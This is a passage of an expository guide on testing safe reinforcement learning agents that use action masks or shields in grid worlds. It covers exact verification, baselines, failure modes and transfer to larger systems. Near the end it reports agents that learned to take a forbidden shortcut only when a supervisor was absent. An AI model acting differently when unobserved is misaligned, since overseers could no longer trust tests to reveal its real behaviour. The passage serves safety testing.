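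Brorholt and colleagues combined the two approaches. They calculated each final policy's violation probability with the model checker PRISM, but estimated its reward from 1,000 episodes, because PRISM could not handle a mix of positive and negative rewards.

An exact answer applies only to the model used to calculate it, so it would miss the danger of a conveyor that the model leaves out. Running sampled episodes in the real environment can reveal such an error, so a designer should use both methods where violations during testing are harmless.

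The calculation can also be slow, because the program needs the policy's action in every reachable state. It took at most five seconds for each of Gross and colleagues' trained networks. For one of the language models, which reasons at length before answering, it took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake. On a simple stock-trading task, the program had not finished with that model after five hours.

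### Fair comparisons

A masked agent's results mean little without other agents to compare them with. Each of these shows something different:

- **An unmasked agent with no penalty** shows how dangerous the grid is and how much reward the constraint costs.
- **An agent with only a penalty** shows whether the mask was necessary. The designer should try several sizes of penalty, since a poor choice can make this method look worse than it is.
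- **A constrained learner**, such as CPO or PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, shows what an agent can achieve with a cost signal and no model. It needs the same safety limit and enough time to converge.
- **An agent with an oracle mask** shows how much of any shortfall comes from errors in the learned mask and how much from the difficulty of the task.

Few experiments include them all. Brorholt and colleagues compared their learned shields with a penalized agent and an oracle shield, but not with a constrained learner. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* used an oracle shield and a shield based on point estimates. This comparison isolates the effect of estimating the model, but it can't show how much danger the shields prevented because it lacks an unshielded agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* covered more alternatives, comparing its method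 with an unshielded agent, a penalized agent, a Lagrangian agent and a shield over single actions.

The agents should also have the same information, because a map of the lava is itself an advantage. If they don't, the test report should state the difference.

The designer needs several training runs because the same algorithm can produce a safe policy in one run and an unsafe one in the next. If one run in five produced an unsafe policy, a test with three runs would miss the problem about half the time, and a test with 20 runs about 1% of the time. Brorholt and colleagues repeated each setting 100 times, but many of the experiments on shields use only three to five runs. The designer should report the worst run as well as the average. Discarding the worst quarter of runs, as Leike and colleagues did to reduce noise, would be a mistake in a safety test.

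### Common failures and how to find them

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Empty masks | The fallback chooses many of the actions | List every state where no action meets the threshold, with the risk of the fallback action |
| An agent that circles | No violations, but many episodes reach the time limit | Calculate the best chance of reaching the goal using only allowed moves |
| A wrong mapping from observation to model state | Violations straight after allowed moves | Place the agent in every cell and compare the model's state with the true one |
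| A look-ahead that is too short | The agent enters states where every action is dangerous | Recalculate the risks over the whole episode |
| An outdated mask | Moves fail more often than the model predicts | Compare recent counts with the model's probabilities |
| A changed grid | Violations in places that used to be safe | Compute an oracle mask for the new map and list the moves on which the two differ |

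Empty masks can be common. In the aircraft environment, Brorholt and colleagues' shield used its fallback most of the time, and 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe despite a threshold of 5%.

The check in the table shows why an agent is circling. If the best chance of reaching the goal is 0, as it is when the mask blocks south at D7, the mask blocks every route. If it is 1, the agent has failed to learn a route that the mask allows.

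A wrong mapping can be hard to notice in ordinary runs. Suppose a programming error shifts every position up by one row, so that an agent at D3 receives the mask for C3. That mask allows the move south, which is safe at C3 but leads into lava from D3. A program that only compared each move with the model's prediction would miss the error on open floor, because the agent's real and modelled positions change in the same way. The MiniGridSafe grids of Pranger and Könighofer avoid this danger because they need no hand-written mapping.

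Doubling a short look-ahead to see whether anything changes is an unreliable check because, in the crossroads environment, nothing changed until the look-ahead reached 100 steps.

Even a small change to the map can make the masked agent unsafe. If D4 turned to lava in the example grid, only three of the moves the old mask allows would become unsafe. But one of them, the step east from D3, is on the agent's usual route, so the agent would enter the lava in every episode.

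### From a small grid to a larger system

A good result on a grid shows that the method works under the tested conditions and that the program has no obvious errors. It can also show, for example, that a learned mask allowed fewer violations than a penalty on the same task. But the violation rate doesn't carry over to a larger system. In Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments, the shielded agent won most games in the smallest maze and none in the largest.

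The evidence on whether learned behaviour transfers is mixed. Gross took six networks that could complete two taxi jobs with certainty and tested them, unchanged, on three jobs. Four also completed the third job with certainty, although the language models that wrote the networks had never seen the longer task. The other two never completed it. The two-job results did not distinguish the two groups, because the failures occurred in states that exist only after the second job. These networks had no mask, but an agent that relies on a learned mask could fail in the same way in states it never reached during training.

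Other results are also mixed. Entezami and colleagues' danger detector still prevented most collisions on larger grids, but Leike and colleagues' agents failed after a lava bridge moved by one cell.

A safety proof for a small model can carry over to a larger system more reliably than an agent's observed behaviour. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that a shield computed from a small safety abstraction keeps its guarantee in the full system, even one with infinitely many states. The proof assumes that the abstraction captures everything that affects safety and that the true probabilities lie within the estimated intervals. The designer should therefore test both assumptions in the larger system, as well as checking the agent's record there.

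The proof that the shield still allows nearly the best safe return also requires that the agent's history in the small model determine its full history in the real system. The coins in Pacman meet this condition, because Pacman's path determines which coins are left. If the small model leaves out something that changes at random, the agent may stay safe but lose more reward than necessary.

A test can also mislead if the agent can tell it is being watched. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for taking a forbidden shortcut, but only when the supervisor is present. Both algorithms they tested learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. A test with the supervisor always present would have found no violations.

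Researchers generally acknowledge these limits. Gross warns that results from environments with at most 16,496 states and networks with two layers of 32 units may not transfer to larger ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* suggests CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, as a next test for its method.

A designer can test the agent on a range of grids before moving from one small grid to a real robot. Gross suggests verifying a policy on several versions of a task, such as different numbers of jobs, and using the failures to improve the policy. For a mask, the versions could differ in the position of the lava, the chance of slipping and the size of the grid. The designer should keep some versions out of training and tuning until the final test, because an agent can get better at one set of grids without becoming safer on others.
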